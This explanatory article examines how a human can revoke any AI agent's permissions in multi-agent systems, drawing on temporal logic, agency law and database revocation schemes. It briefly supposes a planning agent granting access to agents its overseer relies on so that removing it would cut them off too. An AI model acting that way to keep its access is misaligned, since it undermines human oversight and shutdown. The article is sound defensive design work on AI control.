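# A human's power to revoke any AI agent's permissions in a multi-agent system

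## What the requirement says

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on somebody's behalf, such as reading files, sending messages or buying things. In a multi-agent system, agents pass parts of their work to one another, along with permissions. One proposed safeguard is a rule that some human must be able, at all times, to withdraw any permission from any agent in the system, and that the withdrawal must take effect. The rule has no settled name. Security researchers discuss parts of it as cascading revocation (withdrawing a permission together with everything handed on from it), human-rooted delegation, or shutdown.

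Suppose Ana authorises a planning agent to furnish a new office. The planning agent delegates to a purchasing agent, which may pay suppliers from the company account, and to a data agent, which may read the supplier database. Ben in accounts has separately authorised the same data agent to read the same database for his monthly report. The purchasing agent has already queued a €900 payment, which the payment service will execute tonight. Ana then changes her mind and wants to stop everything she started. Her order must account for two agents she did not choose, one of which also works for Ben, and a payment that will go through without further action by any agent.

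### Graphs, credentials and enforcement points

A principal is any person, organisation or program that can hold or grant permissions. A delegation graph shows principals as points and each grant as an arrow from giver to receiver. Here arrows run from Ana to the planning agent, from the planning agent to the purchasing agent and the data agent, and from Ben to the data agent. Ana and Ben are the human roots, the people whose authority is the ultimate source of the agents' permissions. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a formal study of delegation to language agents, uses a separate graph for each right and treats a principal as authorised for that right exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from the root. Deleting the arrow from Ana to the planning agent leaves no path from Ana to any of the three agents, but Ben's arrow still reaches the data agent.

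Each delegation should carry no more authority than the one before it, a rule called attenuation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for distributed agents, requires a child delegation's permissions and scope to fall within its parent's. The child's budget can't exceed what the parent has left, and it must end no later than the parent does. If a parent creates several children at once, their combined budgets must fit within what it has left. For example, if Ana gave the planning agent €5,000, it cannot give two purchasing agents €5,000 each. Attenuation limits how much authority there is to revoke, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can revoke it. An agent could meet all these conditions while holding €50 that nobody can take back.

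An agent proves its permission with a credential, a digital object such as a token or certificate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes identity binding (who acts for whom), delegation (how much authority passes), and the services that enforce the limits. It also describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the service credentials and the agent never holds a reusable one. Such a design would help Ana because she could revoke access at the intermediary without having to find every copy of a credential.

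The enforcement point is where a service finally allows or refuses an action. For the purchasing agent it is the payment service, and for the data agent it is the supplier database. The timing of the check also matters. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares checking at the start of a workflow, at each access, and before delivery of the result. A check at the start would miss Ana's change of mind. Checking each access takes some time, though apparently not much. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) reports a median of 6.8 milliseconds per check on a synthetic graph with about 786,000 relations.

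### The rule and its quantifiers

In words, the rule reads: in every reachable state, for every agent and every permission it holds, some human has an available action after which, within a stated delay, the agent can no longer use that permission. Let R be the set of reachable states, A(s) the agents in state s, P(s, a) the permissions that agent a holds there, H the set of humans and Δ the delay. Then:

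∀s ∈ R, ∀a ∈ A(s), ∀p ∈ P(s, a), ∃h ∈ H : s ⊨ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ ◇≤Δ blocked(a, p)

The last part comes from timed alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for describing what players in a game can bring about within a time limit. It means that h has a strategy that makes "blocked" true within Δ time units, whatever the agents, the services, the network and the remaining humans do.

"Every reachable state" means any situation that delegations, failures and configuration changes can produce in some sequence, including situations nobody planned for. "Every agent" includes the purchasing agent, which Ana never picked. "Every permission" means that each permission must be revocable separately, so that somebody can stop the purchasing agent's payments without removing its access to e-mail.

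An "available action" must be one that the human can find and is in a position to take. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) interprets the strategy operator as a claim that a group "can identify and execute a strategy" for the outcome. If Ana's dashboard shows only the planning agent, a command to block the purchasing agent may exist that she cannot find. Bucci, Caballero and Karp propose in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that systems track whether the person behind a grant can still revoke it at the moment of action, on a scale of five states from normal to permanently incapacitated. If Ana is under anaesthetic, the requirement is met only if somebody else has the power to revoke.

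The strategy must also succeed against players who do not cooperate. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small game in which player III cannot force the system to its goal, because player I can wait until a clock has passed 3 and then move to a place where player III has no influence. A revocation scheme that needs the agent's acknowledgement has the same weakness, because the agent can delay acknowledging. In the same game, player II can force the goal but cannot guarantee reaching it in under 5 time units. A human in player II's position could stop the agent but would not meet the requirement if Δ is less than 5 time units.

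Δ therefore needs a specific value. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* includes a maximum tolerated delay in each delegation record. AEGIS, a small independent specification, limits its kill switch to 60 seconds, counted from the command until no node in the deployment will accept the revoked authority. Δ cannot be zero because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, a revocation and a request can always race each other. If the network breaks, the delay can become unlimited. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body for identity standards, reports a list by Marc Stiegler of seven properties that sharing needs, in which "revocable" is qualified by "modulo network partitions". Enforcement points can keep the delay finite by failing closed, which means refusing any action they cannot confirm. For example, if the payment service refuses requests whenever its last confirmation is more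 than a minute old, the purchasing agent loses its authority within a minute of a cable being cut.

"Blocked" must also mean that no enforcement point accepts this permission from this agent until a human grants it again. Otherwise, the planning agent could undo Ana's revocation a second later by giving the permission back.

### Which human

In the formula above, "some human" may be a different person for each permission. An engineer at the payment service who can freeze the company account satisfies the requirement for the purchasing agent, even if Ana can do nothing herself and cannot reach the engineer.

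The "each authorising human" rule replaces ∃h ∈ H with ∀h ∈ Auth(s, a, p), where Auth is the set of people whose grants support the permission, so Ana has the power in her own right. If that means she can end the data agent's database access outright, she ends Ben's work too, which is over-revocation. In a milder version, each person can withdraw only their own support. *VERA* (2026), a proposed revocation scheme for agents that work across organisations, requires that an agent with another authorising path stay active. But then Ana and Ben can block the data agent only by acting together, written ⟨⟨Ana, Ben⟩⟩ in the logic, so this rule can hold where "some human" fails. It also holds trivially for a permission that no human ever authorised, because Auth is empty.

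"One particular human" moves the quantifier over humans to the front: ∃h ∀s ∀a ∀p. One named person, such as the company's security officer, can withdraw every permission. This rule gives the strongest control over agents of the three and implies the "some human" rule. It also gives the officer power over Ben's work as well as Ana's, and it fails everywhere at once when the officer is unreachable. A group can take the place of a single person. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, allows M out of N verified people to stand at the head of a delegation chain.

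### Four conditions

Discussions of human control over agents tend to treat four conditions as one, though each can fail while the other three hold. The conditions are that every permission traces back to a human (traceability), that a human has the power to withdraw it (power), that the order to withdraw it reaches every agent and every enforcement point (reach), and that no action under the old permission can still take effect (closure).

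Slogans usually express the requirement as traceability. *The Human Root of Trust* (2026), an open framework for accountability, opens with "Every agent must trace to a human." Ibrahim and Li prove that this holds in their own authorisation model. Access to a resource starts with the humans who may use it and passes to agents only through valid delegations, so every agent with access has a chain of delegations back to one of those humans. An agent therefore loses access once no such human has a valid chain to it. It must also have an active session in a matching part of the organisation.

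Traceability can fail even when revocation works. Suppose a deployment script gives the purchasing agent its payment permission through a service account. An administrator can disable the account, and the order reaches the whole system and cancels any queued actions, but the spending can't be traced to any person's authority. Zagarella describes this as current practice, with the chain ending at a key, an account or the identity of a piece of running software. The draft's remedy is a signed record that a biometric check of an identified person took place when the chain began. If a chain includes a claim to such a record and the claim can't be proved, the service must refuse the action.

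An action can lack human authorisation even when a human granted the agents' general permissions. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, accepts an action only if its authority traces back to the user's request through every handoff. For example, three agents may agree that a payment is ready to go even though no one has authorised it.

If the system accepts revocation orders only from the planning agent, power is the one part of the requirement that fails. Every permission traces to Ana, and the planning agent's orders reach every part of the system and leave nothing pending, but Ana can only ask that agent to revoke a permission. Tallam says a delegation model must provide, among other things, revocation at any point in the chain, and finds that no widely deployed authorisation system has a complete solution for agents that delegate to agents.

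Reach is harder to isolate. Suppose Ana's order reaches the payment service and the database but not the purchasing agent, which runs on another firm's servers. The agent keeps submitting payments, and the service refuses them all. This wastes computing time but does Ana no other harm. If the payment service misses the order instead, closure normally fails along with reach, because the service keeps accepting the old credential. *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), an expired IETF draft, calls for a way to express revocation for a delegation chain rather than for a connection. Closing Ana's connection to the planning agent would not affect the agents further down the chain.

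Closure fails in Ana's case because the payment service accepted the €900 payment before her order arrived and will not check the permission again tonight. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a similar case, in which a worker serves two roots. The controller receives a successful response to its cancellation, revokes the starting token and detects that the local process has exited, but a message already in a queue still lets a remote worker turn a reservation into a real effect. The paper also proves, under stated assumptions, that a revoked root can be left with no path to any new effect.

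Whether the formal rule covers the queued payment depends on what counts as "use". If the purchasing agent uses its permission when it submits the payment, the €900 can leave the account without breaking the rule. If the use happens when the service executes the payment, the rule is broken. Only this second, wider reading gives Ana what she asked for. The "some human" rule does not require traceability, because the administrator with power over the service account is enough to satisfy it.

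### Revoking, cancelling, killing, rolling back

Software offers several operations that people loosely call stopping an agent. They change different things.

| Operation | What it changes | What may remain in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking | Withdraws a permission | The payment that the service has already accepted |
| Cancelling | Asks for a task to stop | The purchasing agent's permission to pay, ready for its next task |
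| Killing a process | Ends one running program | The queued payment, agents on other machines, stored credentials |
| Rolling back | Undoes an effect, for example by a refund | Every permission, so the agent can pay again |

Cancellation gives the weakest guarantee. The two main agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents from different vendors. Zhu and Wang explain that cancellation is cooperative in both. The other side acknowledges that it accepted or attempted the cancellation, but this does not prove that the underlying work has ended. They think this design is necessary for remote work that may already have passed an irreversible point. Revoking a token can also fall short, since the token may already have been used to create another token or a scheduled job. Their definition of a successful shutdown excludes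 rollback, so effects that occurred before the shutdown remain.

Ana probably needs to revoke the planning agent's grant and everything that depends on it, cancel the queued payment if the service still allows it, and ask for a refund if it doesn't. Killing the processes saves money but adds little protection beyond what revocation already gives her.

### A stop button that worked on Monday

An invariant is a condition that is true in every state a system can reach. A test of a stop button checks only one of those states. Suppose Ana tries her button on Monday and all three agents lose their permissions within ten seconds. She restores them, and on Tuesday the planning agent delegates to a fourth agent at another company. The fourth agent pays through a service that Ana's system can't control, and no other human can make the service refuse the agent. Nothing broke in between. The system could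 already reach Tuesday's state when the test succeeded, so the invariant was already false on Monday.

To keep an invariant, a system must start in a state where the condition holds and then refuse every step that would break it. The system would have to reject the planning agent's request to delegate to the fourth agent, because no human could revoke the new permission. A stop button, by contrast, does not require the system to refuse any steps before someone presses it.

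Systems reach untested states in ordinary operation, even without an attacker. Tallam reports on a production platform whose gateway was supposed to tie each session to one workspace. When that step failed, the software silently fell back to a global login, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace. Tests run while the step worked would not have revealed the fault. The fix made requests fail whenever the session could not be tied to a workspace.

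Proving an invariant over all reachable states can be hard or impossible. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that, in a general model of access rights, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a given subject could ever acquire a given right. Delegation makes the question more pressing because policy changes by other parties can then create permissions. *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Winsborough and Mitchell, 2003) addressed this problem, and a 2005 article with the same main title (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough) proved that its main security questions are decidable for the delegation systems it studied. These results concern whether somebody can gain a right, whereas the rule about Ana's agents requires that a human can always take one away, so the results do not carry over directly. They do suggest looking for a provable version of the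 rule in systems that restrict how agents may delegate.

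## The law of agency: a power to revoke that the principal cannot sign away

The common law of agency governs cases where one person acts for another, as a broker, a buyer or a lawyer does. It has restricted delegation for centuries and contains the oldest worked-out version of the rule. American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. "Principal" therefore has a narrower meaning in law than in computer security.

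AI agents are not agents in this sense under current doctrine, so the rules apply to them only by analogy, and some don't apply at all. The rules are easiest to follow with people, so suppose Ana had hired a human buyer, Carl, to furnish her office.

### Why a contract cannot remove the power

Actual authority is the authority an agent has from the principal, whatever outsiders believe. Under section 3.10, Carl's actual authority ends when Ana tells him she revokes it, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. If she promised in January to keep him on for a year and revokes in March, she has broken a contract and may owe him damages, but he can no longer buy for her. Lawyers would say Ana has the power to revoke at any time during the year, even when she has no right to.

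Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, argues for this from the principal's present wishes. Whether Carl has actual authority depends on whether, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what Ana has said or done that she wishes him to act. Her January promise is evidence of what she wanted in January. Once she tells him in March to stop buying, he cannot reasonably believe that she wants him to continue, and no clause in their contract changes that. If the promise prevailed, Carl could commit Ana to new purchases he knew she did not want, while supposedly acting on her behalf. Damages can compensate him for the income he loses.

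The same test can end authority without any order. If the office burns down, Carl should conclude that Ana no longer wants desks for it, and under section 3.09 his authority to buy them ends. But a payment token works until somebody revokes it or it expires, even if the reason for issuing it has disappeared.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite an official comment that treats the power to revoke as part of control. Under the comment, the principal's right of control presupposes that she "retains the capacity throughout the relationship" to assess the agent's work, give instructions and revoke the authority. She must therefore have this capacity for as long as the relationship lasts. The comment also gives the power to the person who granted the authority, whereas the "some human" version of the rule would let any human hold it.

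Carl's authority ends when he has notice of the revocation, but section 3.10 sets no time limit for that notice. He does not have to agree to the revocation or acknowledge it, so he can't block it by staying silent.

### Powers that Ana cannot take back

The Restatement has two main exceptions. The first is a power given as security. Say Ana's company borrows €50,000 and gives the lender the power to sell its delivery van if it misses a repayment. Under section 3.12, such a power protects a title or secures the performance of a duty, and it benefits someone other than the grantor. The grantor must give it when the duty or title arises, or in return for something of value. The second exception is the irrevocable proxy, a power to vote someone else's shares that meets the legal requirements for being irrevocable.

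The case for these exceptions is that some promises are worth making only if they cannot be withdrawn. If Ana could revoke the lender's power on the morning she missed a repayment, the power would be worthless, and the lender would charge more or refuse the loan. Ana therefore benefits from being able to make the power irrevocable. A claim for damages would be a poor substitute, since the lender needs the van when the company has no money to pay them.

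DeMott's argument does not apply to these cases. The lender sells the van for its own benefit, so Ana's current wishes don't matter, and section 3.12 treats the lender's power as distinct from actual authority. The exception is also narrow, since the power must secure a duty separate from any that Ana owes the holder simply because he is her agent. An unpaid commission therefore doesn't make Carl's authority irrevocable.

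Such powers can also end. Under section 3.13, the lender's power ends when the company repays the loan, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. Someone at the lender can therefore always release Ana, so the "some human" rule still holds for the van even though Ana no longer has her own power over it.

### Do AI agents need irrevocable permissions?

Revoking an AI agent's permission stops new commitments but leaves existing ones in place. If the purchasing agent orders forty desks on Monday, within its permission, and Ana revokes that permission on Tuesday, the company still owes the price. So for most deals, a supplier can deal with the agent without depending on its permission lasting, even though that permission could be revoked at any time.

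The objection is stronger where the agent has to do something later. Suppose the supplier will build custom desks only if a program holds the company's deposit and releases it on delivery. If Ana can withdraw the program's permission in the meantime, the deposit does not protect the supplier. This resembles the lender's power over the van, and the law's treatment of that power suggests a design. An escrow company, a neutral holder of money, could run the program, and its staff could stop it in an emergency. Until the desks arrive, Ana could stop it only with the supplier's consent. This would protect the supplier without requiring a program that nobody can stop, and Ana would give up her own power over only one sum for a limited time.

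Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a related problem in which a digital platform can block AI agents that its users have authorised. The user and the agent's provider first invest in making the agent work on that platform. Once they have, the platform can threaten to block the agent and demand a larger share of the gains. Because the user and provider foresee this, they invest too little. Removing the platform's power to block agents restores the incentive to invest, but leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harms to others. Zhang and Xu favour protecting an agent's access only while it meets verifiable conditions, one of which is that the user can revoke its authority.

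Similarly, a supplier that adapts its ordering system to Ana's agent would lose the investment if she revoked its permissions. But the model restricts the platform's power to exclude the agent and preserves the user's power to revoke, so it doesn't justify an agent that Ana can't stop. A cancellation fee or a deposit would protect the supplier in most cases. The commitment objection justifies irrevocable permissions only for specific sums and obligations with a defined end. An AI agent's general permission to buy, sell or negotiate is more like Carl's authority than the lender's.

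### Subagents

Carl may want to pass some of the work to a colleague, Dora. An agent generally may not do this, but *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes two exceptions from the Restatement's comments. Carl may appoint Dora if something Ana has said or done leads him to reasonably believe that she consents. He may also do so in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, when he can't reach Ana and has to act to protect her interests.

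If Carl had authority to appoint her, Dora is a subagent. Under section 3.15, she is an agent of both Carl and Ana, and Carl answers to Ana for Dora's conduct. Ana can therefore revoke Dora's authority directly, without relying on Carl to pass the order on.

Under section 210 of India's Contract Act of 1872, when an agent's authority ends, so does the authority of the subagents he appointed, so Dora would lose her authority when Carl lost his. Section 3.15 of the Restatement does not settle this question, but the other sections usually lead to the same result. Dora's job is to perform functions that Carl agreed to perform for Ana, so once she learns that Ana has dismissed him, she should normally conclude that Ana no longer wants her to continue.

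Until then, though, Dora may reasonably believe that Ana wants the work done, and if she does, her actual authority continues. The revocation therefore takes effect for each person when they hear of it. Dora's authority also depends on why Carl leaves. If he dies halfway through the job, his authority ends at once, but Dora may have good grounds for thinking that Ana wants her to finish. A delegation graph in which authority exists only along a path from Ana would end Dora's authority in both cases.

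### When the principal dies or loses capacity

A principal who dies or loses capacity can no longer revoke an agent's authority. The common law's basic rule is that the authority then ends, though usually only after notice.

| Event | When Carl's actual authority ends |
|---|---|
| Ana revokes | When Carl has notice |
| Ana dies | When Carl has notice of her death |
| Ana loses capacity | When Carl has notice that the loss is permanent, or that a court has found her to lack capacity |
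| The principal is a company, and it ceases to exist or begins to wind up | At once, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Carl dies | At once |

These rules, from sections 3.07 and 3.08, come close to failing closed, but if Ana is in a coma from which she may recover, Carl keeps his authority and she cannot revoke it. The common law alone therefore does not satisfy the rule in every state, and somebody else must be able to act for her.

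A durable power of attorney is designed to widen this gap. Under section 3.08, a written document may let an agent's authority begin when the principal loses capacity, or make it irrevocable despite that loss. People sign such documents because an ordinary agent's authority would lapse just when they need someone to pay their bills. They accept that they will be unable to supervise the agent. The rule then holds only if another person, such as a court-appointed guardian, can revoke the power. Organisations face the same problem when a responsible officer is absent.

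AI agents are durable by default. The purchasing agent's credential doesn't depend on Ana being alive, so the agent can go on buying after her death until the credential expires or somebody intervenes. Bucci and colleagues propose checking the grantor's condition, which would bring software closer to the common law's ordinary rule. That would be a mistake for some tasks. For example, an agent that orders Ana's medicines should probably keep working under someone else's control while she is in hospital.

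### Third parties who have not heard

Suppose Ana revokes Carl's authority on Monday. On Tuesday he orders ten chairs from a supplier who has sold to her through him for years and doesn't know about the revocation. Ana will probably have to pay. Carl has lost his actual authority but still has apparent authority, a power to bind Ana that is based on what outsiders reasonably believe because of her own words or conduct. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that Carl acts for her.

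Revoking an AI agent's authority may not protect its user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the English case of Drew v Nunn (1879) to show why. Nunn had represented to a trader that his wife had authority to buy on his account. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader had no notice of it and kept supplying her. The court held Nunn liable for the goods, although he had been unable to warn anyone.

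Almost everyone who uses agents would be worse off if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones. Desai and Riedl point out that third parties could then never rely on an agent. Principals would lose most of the benefit of having one. A shorter article, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), makes the principal responsible for managing apparent authority. That seems fair between Ana and the supplier, because she knows about the revocation and can tell him.

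A complete revocation of an AI agent's permissions must therefore reach both the agent and the third parties it deals with. If it reaches only the agent, the agent's permission ends, but a supplier may still accept the agent's orders and hold Ana to them.

### What survives when the agent is software

The Restatement explicitly excludes software. A comment that Kolt quotes describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", incapable of being principals or agents, though it includes the qualifier "at present". Some scholars reject this view, arguing that agency law already deals with intelligent agents who use discretion and depart from instructions. Others think that treating AI systems as legal agents would do harm. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, notes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. Users might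 therefore escape responsibility in the cases where they had lost the most control over the systems.

Desai and Riedl give two reasons why the doctrine doesn't fit software. Agency requires mutual consent, and software cannot consent. The law also uses liability to discipline agents, but a program does not fear being sued. If Carl knowingly orders chairs after his dismissal, Ana can try to recover the cost from him. She can't recover anything from the AI purchasing agent, though she may have a claim against the company that supplied it. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do this.

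Ana's most serious loss is the protection of section 3.10. The purchasing agent is not her agent in law, so the section does not guarantee her the power to stop it. Her relationship with the vendor will usually depend on the vendor's terms of service, which might provide no way to revoke a single permission. She may never have the power to revoke the software's permissions, a power she could not sign away with Carl, unless the vendor provides it or legislation requires it.

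The protection of third parties carries over to AI agents much better. A customer who relies on a company's chatbot is relying on the company's decision to put it there. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, argues that apparent authority already covers this case without making AI a legal person. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger, but the tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority. Ana should expect similar treatment if she revokes her agent's permission without telling suppliers.

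Blycha and colleagues accept that agency law's ban on unauthorised delegation to subagents does not govern AI agents, but they think the reason for the ban may apply even more strongly to AI agents. The ban protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to rely on, and an AI agent can create subagents faster than anyone could review them. Kolt cites Alan Chan and colleagues' observation that stopping an AI agent may also mean intervening on its subagents.

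### Carrying revocations to counterparties by machine

Human principals used to solve the notice problem with letters and telephone calls. An AI agent may deal with hundreds of businesses in an hour, too many for Ana to call. Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would notify those businesses automatically.

AULA requires every participating AI agent to appear in a public registry, linked to an identified person or company. Contracts with machine-readable clauses define what the agent may do. A checkpoint called a legal interlock tests each covered action against those clauses before the action proceeds, and each counterparty has its own interlock. When Ana revokes the planning agent's authority, her control system sends the revocation to that agent's interlock, which blocks further actions. The revocation also invalidates every credential derived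 from the planning agent's, including the purchasing agent's. A network sends the revocation to the counterparties' interlocks, and the registry records it afterwards.

Some counterparties will miss the message, so each credential also expires after a set time. If the purchasing agent's credential lasts thirty minutes, a supplier cut off from the network can rely on it for at most thirty minutes after Ana revokes the agent's authority. This limits Ana's legal exposure. The system records when the authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped, which would help a court decide who bears losses incurred between those two times.

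The legal effect comes from changing what a supplier can reasonably believe. A supplier who has agreed to check credentials through AULA, and goes ahead after a check fails, would find it hard to claim that it relied on the agent's authority. The contract can also make a revocation count as notice from the moment the registry records it, but only for businesses that signed the contract. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a registry entry gives notice to outsiders depends on legislation, so the rule in Drew v Nunn would still apply to outsiders.

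The proposal's contracts may set periods for notice or for remedying a breach, and AULA enforces those periods before a revocation takes effect, which is in tension with section 3.10. These periods can prevent damage from an abrupt stop, and AULA can narrow an agent's permissions as a milder alternative. But a contract that applied a seven-day period to Ana's own order would deprive her for a week of a power she would always have kept over Carl. Under a safer design, her order would block new commitments at once, and she would use the seven days to settle what she owes the other side.

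AULA is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues leave its detailed message formats to future standards work and list testing in practice among the open questions. AULA also depends on wide adoption, because a business outside the system has no interlock to block a revoked agent.

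## Delegation graphs: who may revoke whose grant

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, Ana can dismiss Dora even though Carl appointed her. Multi-user databases, which have managed chains of permissions since the 1970s, started with the opposite rule, that only the person who made a grant can withdraw it.

### Grant and revoke in a database

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how users grant and revoke rights in System R, a database that IBM was then developing. Whoever creates a table holds every right over it, such as reading or inserting rows, and can grant those rights to others, with or without the option to pass them on. Only the user who made a grant can revoke it. *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases.

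An agent may have passed a right on before losing it. Griffiths and Wade therefore define revocation as leaving the system as if the revoked grant had never happened. System R computes the result from timestamps, without replaying the whole history. When an agent loses a grant, the system finds the earliest remaining grant that lets the agent pass the right on. It revokes every grant of that right the agent made before that time, then repeats the procedure for each recipient. If no such grant remains, it revokes all the agent's grants of that right.

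Suppose Ana created the supplier table, and each of these grants of the right to read it includes the option to pass it on:

| Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ana | Planning agent |
| 15 | Ana | Purchasing agent |
| 20 | Planning agent | Data agent |
| 30 | Purchasing agent | Planning agent |

At time 40, Ana revokes her grant to the planning agent. The planning agent can still read the table because the purchasing agent also granted it access, at time 30. But the planning agent granted the data agent access at time 20, before the purchasing agent's grant, so the data agent loses access. Replaying the history without Ana's grant gives the same result, since the planning agent would have had nothing to pass on at time 20. If the purchasing agent had made its grant at time 18, the data agent would have kept its access.

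Ana's order has removed a different agent from the one she named, which still has access. She can't delete the purchasing agent's grant to the planning agent because she didn't make it, but she can revoke her own grant to the purchasing agent, which would also end the planning agent's access.

The timestamps also handle agents that grant each other the same right. Suppose Ana grants the right to the planning agent at time 10, the planning agent grants it to the data agent at 20, and the data agent grants it back at 30. When Ana revokes her grant, a simple check would leave both agents with access because each still has a grant from the other, even though neither grant traces back to a human. Under the timestamp rule, the earliest grant the planning agent still holds dates from 30, so the grant it made to the data agent at 20 is revoked. The data agent then holds no grant, so its grant to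 the planning agent is revoked too.

Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the original mechanism could deny people rights they should have kept, and corrected it by storing repeated grants separately. In the example in the table, suppose the planning agent had granted access to the data agent again at time 35. System R would have ignored the repeated grant and kept only the timestamp 20, so the data agent would have lost access at time 40. It should have kept access, because the repeated grant would have come after the purchasing agent's grant at time 30 and so would have been valid without Ana's grant.

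Even a correct mechanism can surprise Ana, because the result of revoking her grant depends on the purchasing agent's grant, which she can't see. Griffiths and Wade propose an optional label. If Ana labels her grant and the planning agent passes the right to the data agent under the same label, revoking Ana's grant also revokes the data agent's, whatever other grants the planning agent holds. But the planning agent chooses whether to use the label, so a system for AI agents should probably attach it automatically.

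### Three ways in which revocations differ

People don't always want revoking a grant to undo every grant that depends on it. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* (Cramer and Casini) contrasts an employee who moves to another post, whose earlier grants should stand, with one who has abused their rights, whose grants should be revoked. Similarly, Ana might withdraw the planning agent's permission because a better version is available, or because a malicious document has taken control of the agent. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added non-cascading revocation to Griffiths and Wade's model. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) then classified the revocation schemes used in databases along three dimensions.

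Revocations differ on three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight schemes. Propagation is whether the loss of permissions spreads to agents further down the delegation chain. A local revocation affects only the agent it names, while a global one also affects agents that depended on that agent. Dominance is whether the revocation overrides other grants to the same agent. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place, while a strong one removes any whose grantors depend on the revoker for their own authority. Resilience is whether the revocation lasts. A deletion removes a grant, which somebody else can then replace. A negative revocation instead adds a prohibition, which can block new grants as well as existing ones.

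Suppose Ana lets the planning agent and the purchasing agent read the supplier database and pass that right on. The purchasing agent also lets the planning agent read, but this time not pass the right on. The planning agent gives the full right to the data agent, which lets a reporting agent read. Ana then revokes her grant to the planning agent. Applying the definitions in Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, gives these results for the four kinds of deletion:

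| Scheme | Planning agent | Purchasing agent | Data agent | Reporting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local | Reads, can't pass on | Keeps access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Weak global | Reads, can't pass on | Keeps access | Loses access | Loses access |
| Strong local | Loses access | Keeps access | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Strong global | Loses access | Keeps access | Loses access | Loses access |

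Under a weak local deletion, Ana's order succeeds, but all four agents can still read the database. Under a weak global deletion, the agent she named oddly keeps its access while the two that depended on it lose theirs. Only a strong global deletion removes the planning agent's access and all the access that came from it.

Under the local schemes, the data agent keeps its permissions because a grant from Ana replaces the planning agent's grant. Ana becomes the direct grantor for an agent she never chose, but she can later remove that agent on its own if she knows the new grant exists.

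Strong revocations can also remove too much access. Cramer and Casini found that the effect of a strong global deletion can depend on whether another grant is made just before it. Suppose Ana has granted access to both the planning agent and the data agent, and is about to remove the planning agent. If the planning agent first grants access to the data agent, the data agent loses even the access Ana gave it directly. If Ana acts first, the data agent is unaffected. A planning agent trying to keep its access could exploit this by granting access to every agent Ana relies on, so that removing it would remove their access too. Cramer and Casini redefine the revocation schemes to avoid such faults.

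### Granting again after a revocation

After a strong global deletion, the purchasing agent still has the right to pass access on, so it could restore the planning agent's access a second later. Ana would have to repeat her order each time it did. A safety rule therefore has to control new grants as well as existing ones.

Ana could withdraw the purchasing agent's right to pass access on, but she would need to do the same for every other agent that could readmit the planning agent. Prohibiting the planning agent itself is simpler, but whether that works depends on which takes precedence when a grant and a prohibition conflict. Hagström and colleagues leave this open. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019) explain both outcomes in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*. If grants take precedence, the prohibition has no lasting effect, because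 a new grant from the purchasing agent overrides it. If prohibitions take precedence, Ana's order blocks every grant to the planning agent, and the distinction between weak and strong revocation disappears. Prohibitions should take precedence when the purpose is to stop an AI agent.

Ana can also use a prohibition to pause an agent. Lifting the prohibition restores the earlier grants, though after a local revocation the system must also remove the substitute grants it made in her name. But an agent that could issue prohibitions could disable other agents that Ana needs. The 2019 report treats the right to grant and the right to prohibit as separate, so Ana can let the planning agent issue grants without letting it issue prohibitions.

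### What a single root can always do

Consider a graph with one human root, r, and one permission. An agent has the permission exactly when a path of current grants leads from r to that agent, and every enforcement point checks for such a path each time the permission is used. Every path from r begins with a grant that r made, so if r withdraws all her grants, no path is left and every agent loses the permission.

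The root doesn't need a map of the graph to revoke a permission. The agents can't undo the revocation by granting the permission to one another, because none of those grants starts at r. This depends on agents being unable to make grants in Ana's name, for example by using her account, and on the system checking permissions at each use. System R checks a user's rights to a table only once per transaction, so a revocation after the check has no effect until that transaction ends.

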